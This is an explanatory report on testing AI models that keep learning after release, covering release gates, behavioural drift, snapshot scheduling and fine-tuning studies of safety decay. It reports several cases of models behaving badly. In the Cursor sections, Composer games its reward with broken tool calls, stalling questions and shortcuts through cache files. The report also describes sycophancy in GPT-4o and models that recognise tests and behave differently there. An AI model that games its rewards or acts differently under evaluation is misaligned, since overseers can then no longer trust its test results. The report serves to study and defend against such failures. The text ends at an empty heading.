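# Can release-based regression suites validate models that keep learning after deployment?

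## What does passing a release test show, and what does continued learning change?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, and their behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings called weights, which developers set by training the model on data. Most developers then stop training, test the model and release it, and the weights stay fixed until a new version replaces them. In continual learning, the model keeps changing after release. This is useful because a fixed model has no information about a software library that appeared last month, and it repeats a mistake however often a user corrects it. But continual learning breaks the assumption behind most AI testing that the model in service is the one the testers examined.

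### The release cycle

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. To freeze the model, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, when training stops. Evaluation and deployment both use that copy. Testers run a regression suite on it, a fixed collection of tests repeated for each new version to check that earlier behaviour has not got worse. The idea comes from software engineering, where repairing one part of a program often breaks another. A suite for a language model might include coding problems, factual questions and several hundred requests for malware that the model should refuse.

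A release gate is the rule that turns the scores into a decision. In a simple form it compares the new version with a reference model, usually the version already in service. Write s_j(θ) for the score of model θ on test j. The gate lets the new version through if, for every j,

s_j(θ_new) ≥ s_j(θ_ref) − δ_j

where δ_j is the loss the developer will tolerate on that test. A tolerance of zero would block many harmless versions, because a model that samples its answers at random scores a little differently on each run.

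Real release gates have more stages. GitHub, whose Copilot product suggests a programmer's next edit, trains dozens of candidate models a month. It runs them on targeted test cases, then has engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use them daily. The most promising go on to handle a small share of real requests in an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of users.

### What a pass shows

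A pass is fairly narrow statistical evidence. Suppose testers send 500 malware requests and the model refuses them all. If its true rate of compliance with such requests were p, the chance of 500 refusals would be (1 − p)^500, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.6%. So the testers can rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that the model complies with more than six such requests in a thousand. They can say this about that checkpoint, and about requests drawn in the same way as the 500. Carrying the result over to deployment takes three further assumptions:

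- same weights: the tested weights are the deployed weights;
- coverage: the tests cover the behaviour that matters;
- resemblance: use is enough like the tests for answers in one to predict answers in the other.

Developers can ensure the first by procedure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports results from the final snapshots except where noted. Anthropic also promises customers in *Model IDs and versioning* that it will not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and it gives each new version a new name.

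A release suite can miss a problem even when the model's weights do not change after deployment. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the few users in its A/B tests had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the episode as a premature release, but a delay would probably not have helped much if OpenAI had kept the same suite.

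Release tests can miss failures that appear when conditions in use differ from those in the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures, and it paused access to the model. The problem is harder when a model can distinguish a test from real use. Anthropic found significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5, which did not always express it in words. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, research lead on the coding model Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behaves differently there than in production.

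With a frozen model, then, "same weights" is the dependable assumption of the three, and it is the one that continued learning removes.

### Drift is a change in behaviour

Write θ₀ for the tested model and θₜ for the model in service at time t. When a model keeps learning, each version grows out of the one before:

θₜ = U(θₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

Here Dₜ is the data that arrived in the latest interval and U is the learning procedure. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on the small open model Qwen3-8B. It uses the same form and lets U be almost anything, including an edit to the model's instructions or a note in an external memory. After each stage of learning, the researchers test the current version on every stage's questions, which gives a grid of scores with one row per version and one column per test set. In this grid, a regression suite checks whether the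 scores in a column fall from one version to the next.

Comparing θₜ with θ₀ number by number would miss what matters to users. Let pₜ(y | x) be the probability that the whole deployed system gives answer y to request x at time t. Drift is the difference in behaviour between the current model and the tested version:

drift(t) = average over requests x of d( pₜ(· | x), p₀(· | x) )

where d measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities lie. Weights can change without any drift. Swap two units inside a network, together with their connections, and many weights change places while every answer stays the same.

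A model's behaviour can also drift without any change in its weights. Anthropic warns that it sometimes updates the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic around a fixed model, which can cause small differences in behaviour. The company changed some of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of publishing the system card. It had also found that the model responded worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it addressed this mostly through the system prompt, the instructions that precede each conversation on claude.ai.

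The average in the formula depends heavily on which requests go into it, so a drift figure means little unless the reader knows which requests it covers. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for malware, and the refusal rate on those requests drops from 99% to 49%. Only one answer in 20,000 has changed across all traffic, so drift looks negligible even though the model now refuses about half as many malware requests.

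### Five ways of learning after release

"Continual learning" covers several engineering arrangements, and they damage a test result in different places.

| Arrangement | What changes after the test | Where the test result is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent shared checkpoints | Everyone moves to a new version every few hours or days | Coverage |
| Streaming weight updates | The live weights, with each batch of feedback | Same weights |
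| Per-user adapters | Added weights, different for each user | Same weights, then resemblance |
| Test-time training | The weights, while the model processes an input | Same weights; resemblance if the weights reset afterwards |
| Memory added to fixed weights | Stored notes that the model reads | Resemblance |

Frequent shared checkpoints are the mildest case. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the coding tool Cursor can ship a new version of its Composer model every five hours. Each version stays fixed during testing, so the tested weights are the deployed weights. But the suite may not cover what changed, because each version has learned from users' latest reactions and may have changed in a direction that nobody had in mind when writing the tests. Slow methods, such as weeks of expert probing, also do not fit between releases.

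Streaming updates leave no interval between versions for testing. A developer can test a copy, but users will have a later model by the time the results arrive. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source research framework, describes this kind of updating for code completion. The user accepts or rejects a suggestion, the model immediately trains on that reaction, and the updated model goes back online to collect more. Before full deployment, an A/B test checks whether the acceptance rate has risen. Acceptance rate is a sensible measure of usefulness, but a developer would need a different test to check whether the model still refuses what θ₀ refused.

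An adapter is a small set of added weights, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation), that changes a shared base model. The base model θ₀ stays the same and keeps its test result, but user u works with θ₀ + Δᵤ, the base plus that user's adapter, and nobody has tested that combination. The user's requests also differ from those in the test suite. A law firm's adapter learns from legal work and then handles legal work, which a general suite barely samples. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) expects at least as many models as users if models develop through individual use. He describes a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory whose ordinary work slowly adds to a model's capacity to help with a biological weapon.

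Test-time training changes the weights while the model is in use, based on the inputs it is processing. In the variant that *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* examines, the weights return to θ₀ after each input, so the answer to x comes from U(θ₀, x) and doesn't depend on earlier inputs. Testers can run the same procedure, including the learning step, so their results apply to the deployed model's procedure. The remaining risk is unusual inputs, since a very long or hostile document might push the weights to values that no test input produced. Without the reset, the changes from each input carry over to the next, and the model undergoes a stream of updates.

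Memory can have a large effect on a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes Claude's memory as a separate database that the model consults much like a file attachment. When Anthropic had Fable 5 play the card game Slay the Spire with and without note files, the notes improved its performance three times more than they had improved that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI saw cases in which user memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

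In the Qwen3-8B experiments, behaviour changed sharply even when the weights stayed fixed. GEPA, a method that only rewrites the system prompt, raised performance on financial questions by almost 40%. Nearly all of that gain disappeared after a later round on biology, the most severe forgetting in that comparison. Testers who always begin with an empty memory and a fresh prompt are testing a system that long-standing users no longer have.

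### The argument that evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in January 2026 that release findings may not hold for models that keep learning, using an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot as its example. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. If the weights stay frozen, those findings hold until the next version. If the weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion, the model in month six differs from the one that was tested, and the findings could stop being true in three ways.

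The first is capability drift. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Another is refusal erosion. Users object when CodeBot refuses, often because they really are security professionals, and a model that learns from user satisfaction learns that it should usually comply when users object. It then refuses less often, even without an attacker. In the last scenario, CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questioning typical of evaluations and behaves more cautiously under it than in ordinary use. If a government institute had tested model M, its report would cover M, while users would already be using the changed models M′ and M″. The essay describes such an evaluation as having a half-life.

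These are thought experiments with no measurements behind them, and each failure requires different conditions. Capability drift requires only that the model learn from what experts type. Refusal erosion depends on the reward. A developer could block the route the essay describes, though perhaps not others, by keeping disputed refusals out of the feedback or mixing a fixed set of refusals into every round of training. Frozen models already recognize tests, as Anthropic's and Cassano's accounts show, so freezing a model does not prevent this. With continued learning, a model could also get better at recognizing tests after the last one is run.

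The mechanism behind the first two scenarios is well founded. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and what a model learns in safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also expect that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour, through malicious data or accidental unlearning of its safety training. They suggest monitoring after deployment as one remedy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already lists post-release monitoring as a source for its risk assessments.

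A developer can test a changing model by copying it, switching off learning in the copy, testing the copy and then deleting it. This largely avoids a difficulty that the Oxford essay overstates, which is that the model would learn from continuous evaluation and might learn to pass. A change to either the model's memory or its weights can invalidate an earlier test result. The essay distinguishes sharply between the two, which is right for repair, because an operator can delete a harmful document from memory but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights, short of restoring an old checkpoint and losing everything learned since.

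### Who deploys such models now

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative added that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, the most capable general ones, and judged it some way off. Wilf-Townsend had written in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Nothing since has clearly overturned the Initiative's assessment. Goemans and colleagues called current language models largely static in June 2026, and Anthropic still promised fixed weights in November 2026, when its range included Claude Fable 5.2. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-source developer Zyphra, told Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* that failure to solve continual learning was one of the things that could hold AI back.

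The clearest shipped examples come from coding. By late 2025, Cursor was updating Tab, its code-completion model, several times a day, and it later extended the method to Composer. Both are shared checkpoints, and versions for particular organisations were still being explored when Jackson and colleagues wrote. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it. A leading developer therefore owns the systems for very frequent updates, though training a model together with a product is not the same as letting it learn in use.

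Other commercial claims are harder to assess. Musk promised weekly improvements to an earlier Grok model. *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a blog post by the retailer Basenor, cites this as a sign of continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning, but ordinary weekly releases would fit the promise equally well. Radical Ventures, an investor in Writer, says that Writer's "self-evolving models" periodically incorporate short-term insights into their weights.

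Streaming updates and test-time training are still mostly used in research. RLinf is a research framework, and the eight-method comparison used a small open model. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, which Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded with his former student to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Memory, which leaves the weights unchanged, is already an ordinary feature of assistants from several large laboratories, so it is probably the form of continued learning that most users have used.

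## Can the same tests be rerun on frequent snapshots?

A developer can rerun a regression suite on every new version as long as the suite finishes before the next version is due. Cursor has done this with its coding model Composer and published a fairly detailed account. The account also describes two unwanted behaviors that Composer learned from live training. Cursor says it caught one through monitoring but does not explain how it found the other.

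### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer learns through reinforcement learning (RL), which scores a model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Coding models usually do this on simulated tasks. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer, so Cursor also trains on real sessions. Jackson and colleagues described the method, which they call real-time RL, in March 2026. Each round has five steps:

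1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. Its software turns users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights on the basis of those rewards.
4. Cursor runs its evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes into service.

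The whole round takes about five hours. Speed matters for training as well as for freshness because it keeps the data "on-policy", meaning that the model being trained is the same, or nearly the same, as the one that produced it. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. So a test that took a whole day would delay the release and could also make the next update worse.

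Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are close to what the training loop rewards, so they are decent evidence that the training achieved its aim. They are weak evidence about anything else, including security, because a programmer can keep an edit for months without noticing a security hole in it.

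Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that its takeover by SpaceX was complete, and by 30 November the takeover had led to the tool being renamed Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that Grok Build keeps Cursor's agent harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, places more emphasis on the changes and describes a rebuilt agent architecture.

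It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a later post about Composer's training, does not mention it. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes training in conventional stages: a supplemental training run, then fine-tuning on examples, then RL.

### What the rewards taught Composer

A reward hack is behaviour that earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. The first one in Composer involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the model succeeds with probability p. An attempt with valid calls then earns 2p − 1 on average, while a discarded attempt earns 0, so breaking the call gives a better expected result whenever p is below one half. Composer did learn to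 emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples, but the post does not report how anyone noticed the problem.

The second hack was harder to tell from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it did not write. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function did not penalise them however many it asked, so the share of responses with an edit would have kept falling steeply. Cursor says it caught this through monitoring and then changed the reward function.

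The evaluation suites may also have detected these problems, though the post does not mention it. They seem likely to miss the second, because benchmark tasks tend to be fully specified and leave the model little to ask about. A small drop in editing from one five-hour version to the next could also stay within the gate's tolerance, even as the drops add up.

Composer 2.5 found other shortcuts in its simulated tasks. In one, the model had to rewrite a feature that the training software had deleted from a program. It found a leftover Python type checker cache, worked out the file's format and recovered a deleted function signature. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with "agentic monitoring tools". The pass rate would not have revealed them, because this kind of cheating raises it.

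Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work goes wrong, so each hack in effect produces a bug report. This seems right for broken tool calls, but it is much less convincing where users like the fault, as they did with one in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

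That fault was the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which the release gate did not measure. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably increased it because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

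OpenAI checked releases with automated evaluations, hands-on expert testing, safety evaluations and small A/B tests. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used evaluations of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. There was no threshold for when expert testers' doubts should stop a release. OpenAI launched despite those doubts and later called that the wrong decision.

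Rerunning the same suite more often would not have caught the sycophancy, because the suite didn't test for it. OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. Discovering a missing test after release does more harm when more people are using the model, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

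### How often to take a snapshot

Testing more often helps with faults that the suite can measure. In Cursor's loop, the suite runs before deployment, so a fault it can detect should never reach users. When a model updates its live weights, the changes reach users without being tested first, so a snapshot test (a full test of a copy taken from the changing model) can only limit how long a fault lasts.

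Suppose the developer takes a snapshot every T days, the test takes L days, and removing a faulty version takes R days. A fault that appears at a random moment waits T/2 days on average for the next snapshot, so

average exposure = T/2 + L + R

With weekly snapshots, a one-day test and instant removal, a fault lasts an average of 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 days. If the model handles 10 million requests a day and the fault causes one extra failure per 10,000, users see 1,000 extra failures a day, or an average of 4,500 before the fault is removed. A fault that appears just after a snapshot lasts eight days and causes 8,000 extra failures.

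Daily snapshots cut the average to 1.5 days, or 1,500 failures. Hourly snapshots cut it only to about 1,020 failures, and the developer would have to run 24 tests at once. Once snapshots are frequent enough, speeding up the test prevents more failures than adding snapshots.

A developer can also put a price on the choice. Let c be the cost of one test, λ the number of new faults per day and h the harm that a fault does per day. The daily cost is

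c/T + λh(T/2 + L + R)

which is lowest at T = √(2c/λh). If a test costs $1,000, a fault does $1,000 of harm a day and a new fault arrives every 50 days, the best interval is ten days. For faults 100 times as harmful it is one day. The weak input is λ. A developer can estimate it from past snapshots that failed, but that count leaves out every fault the suite missed.

All of this assumes that the first snapshot test after the fault appears will catch it. If a fault causes one failure in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 500 ordinary requests has about a 5% chance of including a failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 requests. If each test catches the fault with probability q, the average exposure rises to T(1/q − 1/2) + L + R. At q = 1/2, the average exposure in the weekly example rises from 4.5 days to 11.5, and the number of failures rises from 4,500 to 11,500.

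Even that is optimistic for a fixed suite, because the formula only holds if each test is an independent chance to find the fault. If the fault affects only certain requests and the suite contains none of them, every run will miss it. Targeted tests do much better when the developer knows which kinds of requests may be affected. A model whose refusal rate on malware requests has dropped from 99% to 49% would comply with about 255 out of 500 such requests, however rare they are in ordinary traffic.

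Faults can also be temporary. If one update introduces a fault and another repairs it a day later, a weekly snapshot has a one in seven chance of capturing it.

### Short suites, long suites and rollback

A five-hour update cycle can produce about 34 checkpoints a week, too many to run slow tests on each. Every repeat of a test also adds a chance of a false alarm. The practical solution is to split the suite into two tiers. The short tier runs at every update and covers basic coding tasks, valid tool calls and a few hundred requests that the model should refuse. The long tier runs at fixed intervals and includes slow tests such as expert attacks and agent tasks that take hours.

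Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, used a similar approach when they adapted the open model Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and journalistic work at Thomson Reuters. They trained the model in stages on prepared data, not from live use, but the testing problem was similar. A lightweight suite measured whether the model was retaining its skills, and a much broader set of benchmarks assessed the result. The average over the broader set rose from 73.0 for the original model to 78.5, but coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9 and a safety measure called robustness fell from 66.7 to 60.3. The model would pass a gate based on the overall average but fail one that allowed no test to fall by more than three points.

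If the long suite takes a day and Composer changes every five hours, the live model is about five versions ahead of the tested one when the results arrive. The developer could freeze learning until the test finishes, so that the tested weights are still live when learning resumes. With one test day a week, the model would learn on the other six. Alternatively, the developer could serve only the tested snapshot while a copy keeps learning. This fully restores the "same weights" assumption, but the copy then learns from sessions with an older model, which is the off-policy training that Cursor wants to avoid.

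Otherwise the developer has to let the untested versions run and be ready to roll back to the last checkpoint that passed the failed test, which may be a week old. The developer can save some of that week's learning by searching the stored checkpoints for the point where the fault began, repeatedly testing the middle one and discarding half. With 34 candidates this takes at most six tests, provided that the fault stayed once it appeared. If the reward caused the fault, the developer also has to fix the reward, because the next round of training would otherwise push the restored model the same way again. Cursor fixed both of its reward hacks by changing how it calculated the reward.

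Rollback also takes time. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April 2025 and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and began a full rollback on Monday. OpenAI says the rollback took around 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable. Adding one day for removal to the weekly example raises the average exposure to 5.5 days, or 5,500 failures. Rollback also doesn't undo what the faulty version has already produced, such as code that users have merged or notes in an assistant's memory.

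### Better than which version?

Rerunning a test also requires deciding what counts as a pass, and the answer can change even when the model doesn't. *Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with self-driving software. Its benchmark, ContinualDrive, starts from a deployed planner, the component that decides where the car should go. It retrains the planner on seven groups of recorded traffic scenes in sequence and tests the resulting checkpoints. The main experiments consist of 24 such runs, 12 each for PlanTF and Diffusion Planner.

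The tests are either open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test gives the planner a recorded scene and measures how far, in metres, its planned path lies from the recorded one. A closed-loop test runs the planner in a simulator for 20 seconds, where each decision affects what happens next, and scores the driving. The nearest equivalents for a language model are answering the last message of a stored conversation (open-loop) and carrying out a whole task (closed-loop).

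Li and colleagues repeatedly resample the test scenes to compute a 95% interval for the difference between one model's score and another's. They call the first model better if the whole interval lies above zero and worse if it all lies below. If the interval includes zero, they report "no detectable change", which does not mean that the two models are equally good.

Each pair of rows below concerns the same trained models and changes one choice in the evaluation. Driving scores run from 0 to 1.

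| Models | Choice | Difference (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF with adapters, final checkpoint | Compared with the version just before it | +0.179 (+0.096 to +0.273) | Better |
| | Compared with the deployed version | −0.150 (−0.263 to −0.039) | Worse |
| PlanTF with adapters and replay of old examples | Open loop, compared with the deployed version | Error 1.53 m smaller (0.30 to 3.06) | Better |
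| | Closed loop, compared with the deployed version | −0.074 (−0.182 to +0.036) | No detectable change |
| Diffusion Planner, full retraining compared with adapters | Final checkpoint only | +0.220 (+0.124 to +0.316) | Full retraining better |
| | Average over all seven checkpoints | −0.054 (−0.101 to −0.008) | Full retraining worse |

The first pair matters most for a model that updates often. PlanTF's last update was a clear improvement only because earlier updates had done so much damage, and a gate that compares each version with its predecessor would have passed it. To find out whether a month of learning has helped, a developer also needs to keep the originally tested version and compare the current model with it.

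The second pair fits a wider pattern. Across the 12 PlanTF runs, the final checkpoint scored better than the deployed one on one open-loop measure six times, but its closed-loop driving score was lower in all 12. Two gates, each based on a different open-loop measure, would together have approved seven of these runs. All seven drove worse than the deployed version in the simulator, three of them detectably. Open-loop tests did identify the runs that had collapsed altogether, so they suit the short tier. Li and colleagues use them this way, running the open-loop test after every update and the simulator at set points.

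In the last pair, the adapter version of Diffusion Planner did well until its seventh update, on scenes with a stationary car, when its score fell by almost half a point. The final score reflects only that drop, while the average mostly reflects the good period before it. The averaged result is borderline, and a stricter test did not confirm it. When the researchers moved the stationary scenes to the fourth update, the planner's score collapsed at that point and largely recovered after the next update. Testing only at the end would have missed a period in which users had a very poor model, so Li and colleagues recommend reporting the final, average and worst scores together.

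Averages over test cases can hide just as much. In one set of PlanTF runs, a typical update flipped the pass/fail result on more than a quarter of the scenes outside the group the model was learning, yet the overall pass rate fell by at most six percentage points. A regression suite should therefore count the cases that used to pass and now fail. Some of these changes are ordinary noise, since two training runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on between 4 and 13 of 56 scenes.

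These updates to two driving planners were simulated by regrouping old recordings. Li and colleagues present the reversals as proof that they can happen, but don't estimate how often they do. Language-model developers still face the same choices of reference, test type and averaging, and have to make them to set up a gate.

A short suite will often show no detectable change, so there also has to be a rule for handling that result. With 56 scenes, ContinualDrive could reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 to 0.17 in the driving score. Two versions of Diffusion Planner showed no detectable change on those 56 scenes. On 630 scenes, they scored 0.820 and 0.829, lower than the deployed planner's 0.851.

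A gate that blocks an update only when the tests detect harm lets more harmful updates through as the test suite shrinks, which is a problem for a suite shortened to fit a five-hour cycle. It is safer to require the whole interval to lie above −δ, where δ is the tolerated loss. With δ = 0.05, PlanTF with replay fails because the lower end of its interval is −0.182, while Diffusion Planner with replay passes with a lower end of −0.042. Under this rule, running too few test cases leads to more blocked updates, which gives developers a reason to run the longer suite.

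## How quickly does a test result go out of date?

How often a developer needs to rerun a suite depends on how quickly updates cause unintended changes in behaviour. Researchers have mostly measured this through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They take a model that refuses harmful requests, fine-tune it on harmless material such as school maths or medical questions, and repeat the safety tests. The model usually refuses fewer harmful requests afterwards, but the size of the drop varies enormously.

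### A single update

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each for one epoch, a single pass through the data, on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-4 then judged the models' answers to harmful requests. The share of answers with the worst possible score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Malware and fraud were among the categories where safety declined most.

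A much smaller update can be enough to make a test result out of date. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, which is 25 weight updates at their settings. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With a LoRA adapter, the rate was 2.4% after the same 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose much less, from 7.3% to 9.1% after 5,000 examples with an adapter.

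The training data matters as well. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 3 to 8 billion weights on harmless data for one epoch with LoRA. They measured the average refusal rate over seven benchmarks before and after training.

| Training data | Models tested | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
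| Maths | 4 | 0.0 to −5.6 |
| Code | 4 | −0.3 to −64.5 |
| General instructions | 4 | −26.4 to −44.2 |
| Medicine | 2 | −15.7 to −23.8 |
| Law | 2 | −28.4 to −35.9 |

Each figure comes from one training run, so differences of a few points mean little, but the range for code is too wide to be noise. Code data barely affected Qwen3-4B but cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 78.1% to 13.6%, so a developer could not have predicted the Llama result from the Qwen result.

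Capability tests often don't show when a safety result has gone out of date. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3.2-3B clinical assistant on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, its score on medical exam questions held steady, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell by 29.5 percentage points from 87.0%.

Even safety tests can give conflicting results for the same model. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, a similar collection. The choice of test can also reverse the conclusion about whether training made a model safer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama-8B model that, after maths training, was much less harmful than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another.

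General safety tests can also miss the behaviour that matters most in a particular product. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, which a gate with a five-point tolerance would allow. On adversarial prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that used attributes such as sex or religion as justification rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Refusals on those prompts fell from 8.3% to zero, but the percentages fit a test of 24 prompts, so the number of refusals probably fell from two to none.

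### Several updates in a row

All of these experiments measure one round of training, but a model that keeps learning goes through many. Two of the studies here follow a sequence of rounds. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples for each, and measured safety after every step. Their safety score is the average of refusals on HarmBench, truthfulness, and freedom from social bias.

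| Training method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With ordinary LoRA, the second and third updates reduced safety more than the first (16.8 and 17.9 points, against 13.1), so multiplying the loss from one update by three would have underestimated the total. The decline slowed later, which the researchers attribute to refusals approaching a floor. Safety fell after every update, whereas the driving planners in the previous section sometimes recovered after a bad one. The order of subjects hardly mattered, as all six orderings of medicine, law and code ended between 40.5 and 44.9. Over those three updates, the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge,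 fell only from 46.1 to 44.8.

The absolute level of the safety score is harder to trust. A starting score of 91.4 requires at least 74% on the truthfulness test even with perfect marks on the other two parts, which is high for this model. The downward trend is probably more reliable. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score also fell, from 88.7 to 39.2 after three updates.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three newer models on general instructions, maths, medicine and reading comprehension, in that order. The attack success rate, averaged over the four stages, was 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B. These averages cannot show whether safety declines steadily. But the rates differed widely between stages, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points for Llama, so a test after one stage would have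 been a poor guide to the next.

### Which examples do the most damage

Bach and colleagues also looked for the training examples responsible. For each example, they computed the size of its gradient, which measures how strongly that example pushes on the weights:

Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ₀)‖

where L is the original model's error on request xᵢ with target answer yᵢ. They then fine-tuned separate copies of a model on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways from Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions. Qwen2.5-7B started with an attack success rate of 2.1%. It rose to 18.4% with the highest-gradient examples, 12.7% with a random selection and 5.8% with examples near the middle of the range.

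The damaging examples were harmless in content and had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 54.6 in the middle group. Many were classification tasks or questions with a brief factual answer. The model would normally write something longer, so training on a one-word target moves it far from its usual behaviour. A filter for harmful content would not catch these examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes the same point about benign examples that weaken safety.

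As a remedy, Bach and colleagues propose discarding examples with unusually high or low error, then training on the 20% of the batch whose gradients lie closest to the median. Over the four-task sequence, this cut Qwen2.5's average attack success rate from 36.7% to 10.2% and Llama's from 44.2% to 18.3%. The method requires no safety data but increases computation by 51%.

Selecting training examples carefully reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. Guo, Chen and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how harmful the direction of their gradients was. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 least harmful examples by that measure still raised its attack success rate to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random ones. This ranking uses the direction of the gradient and not its size, so the result isn't a direct test of the other method, but it is evidence against the idea that a few bad examples cause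 the whole problem.

### How far replay helps

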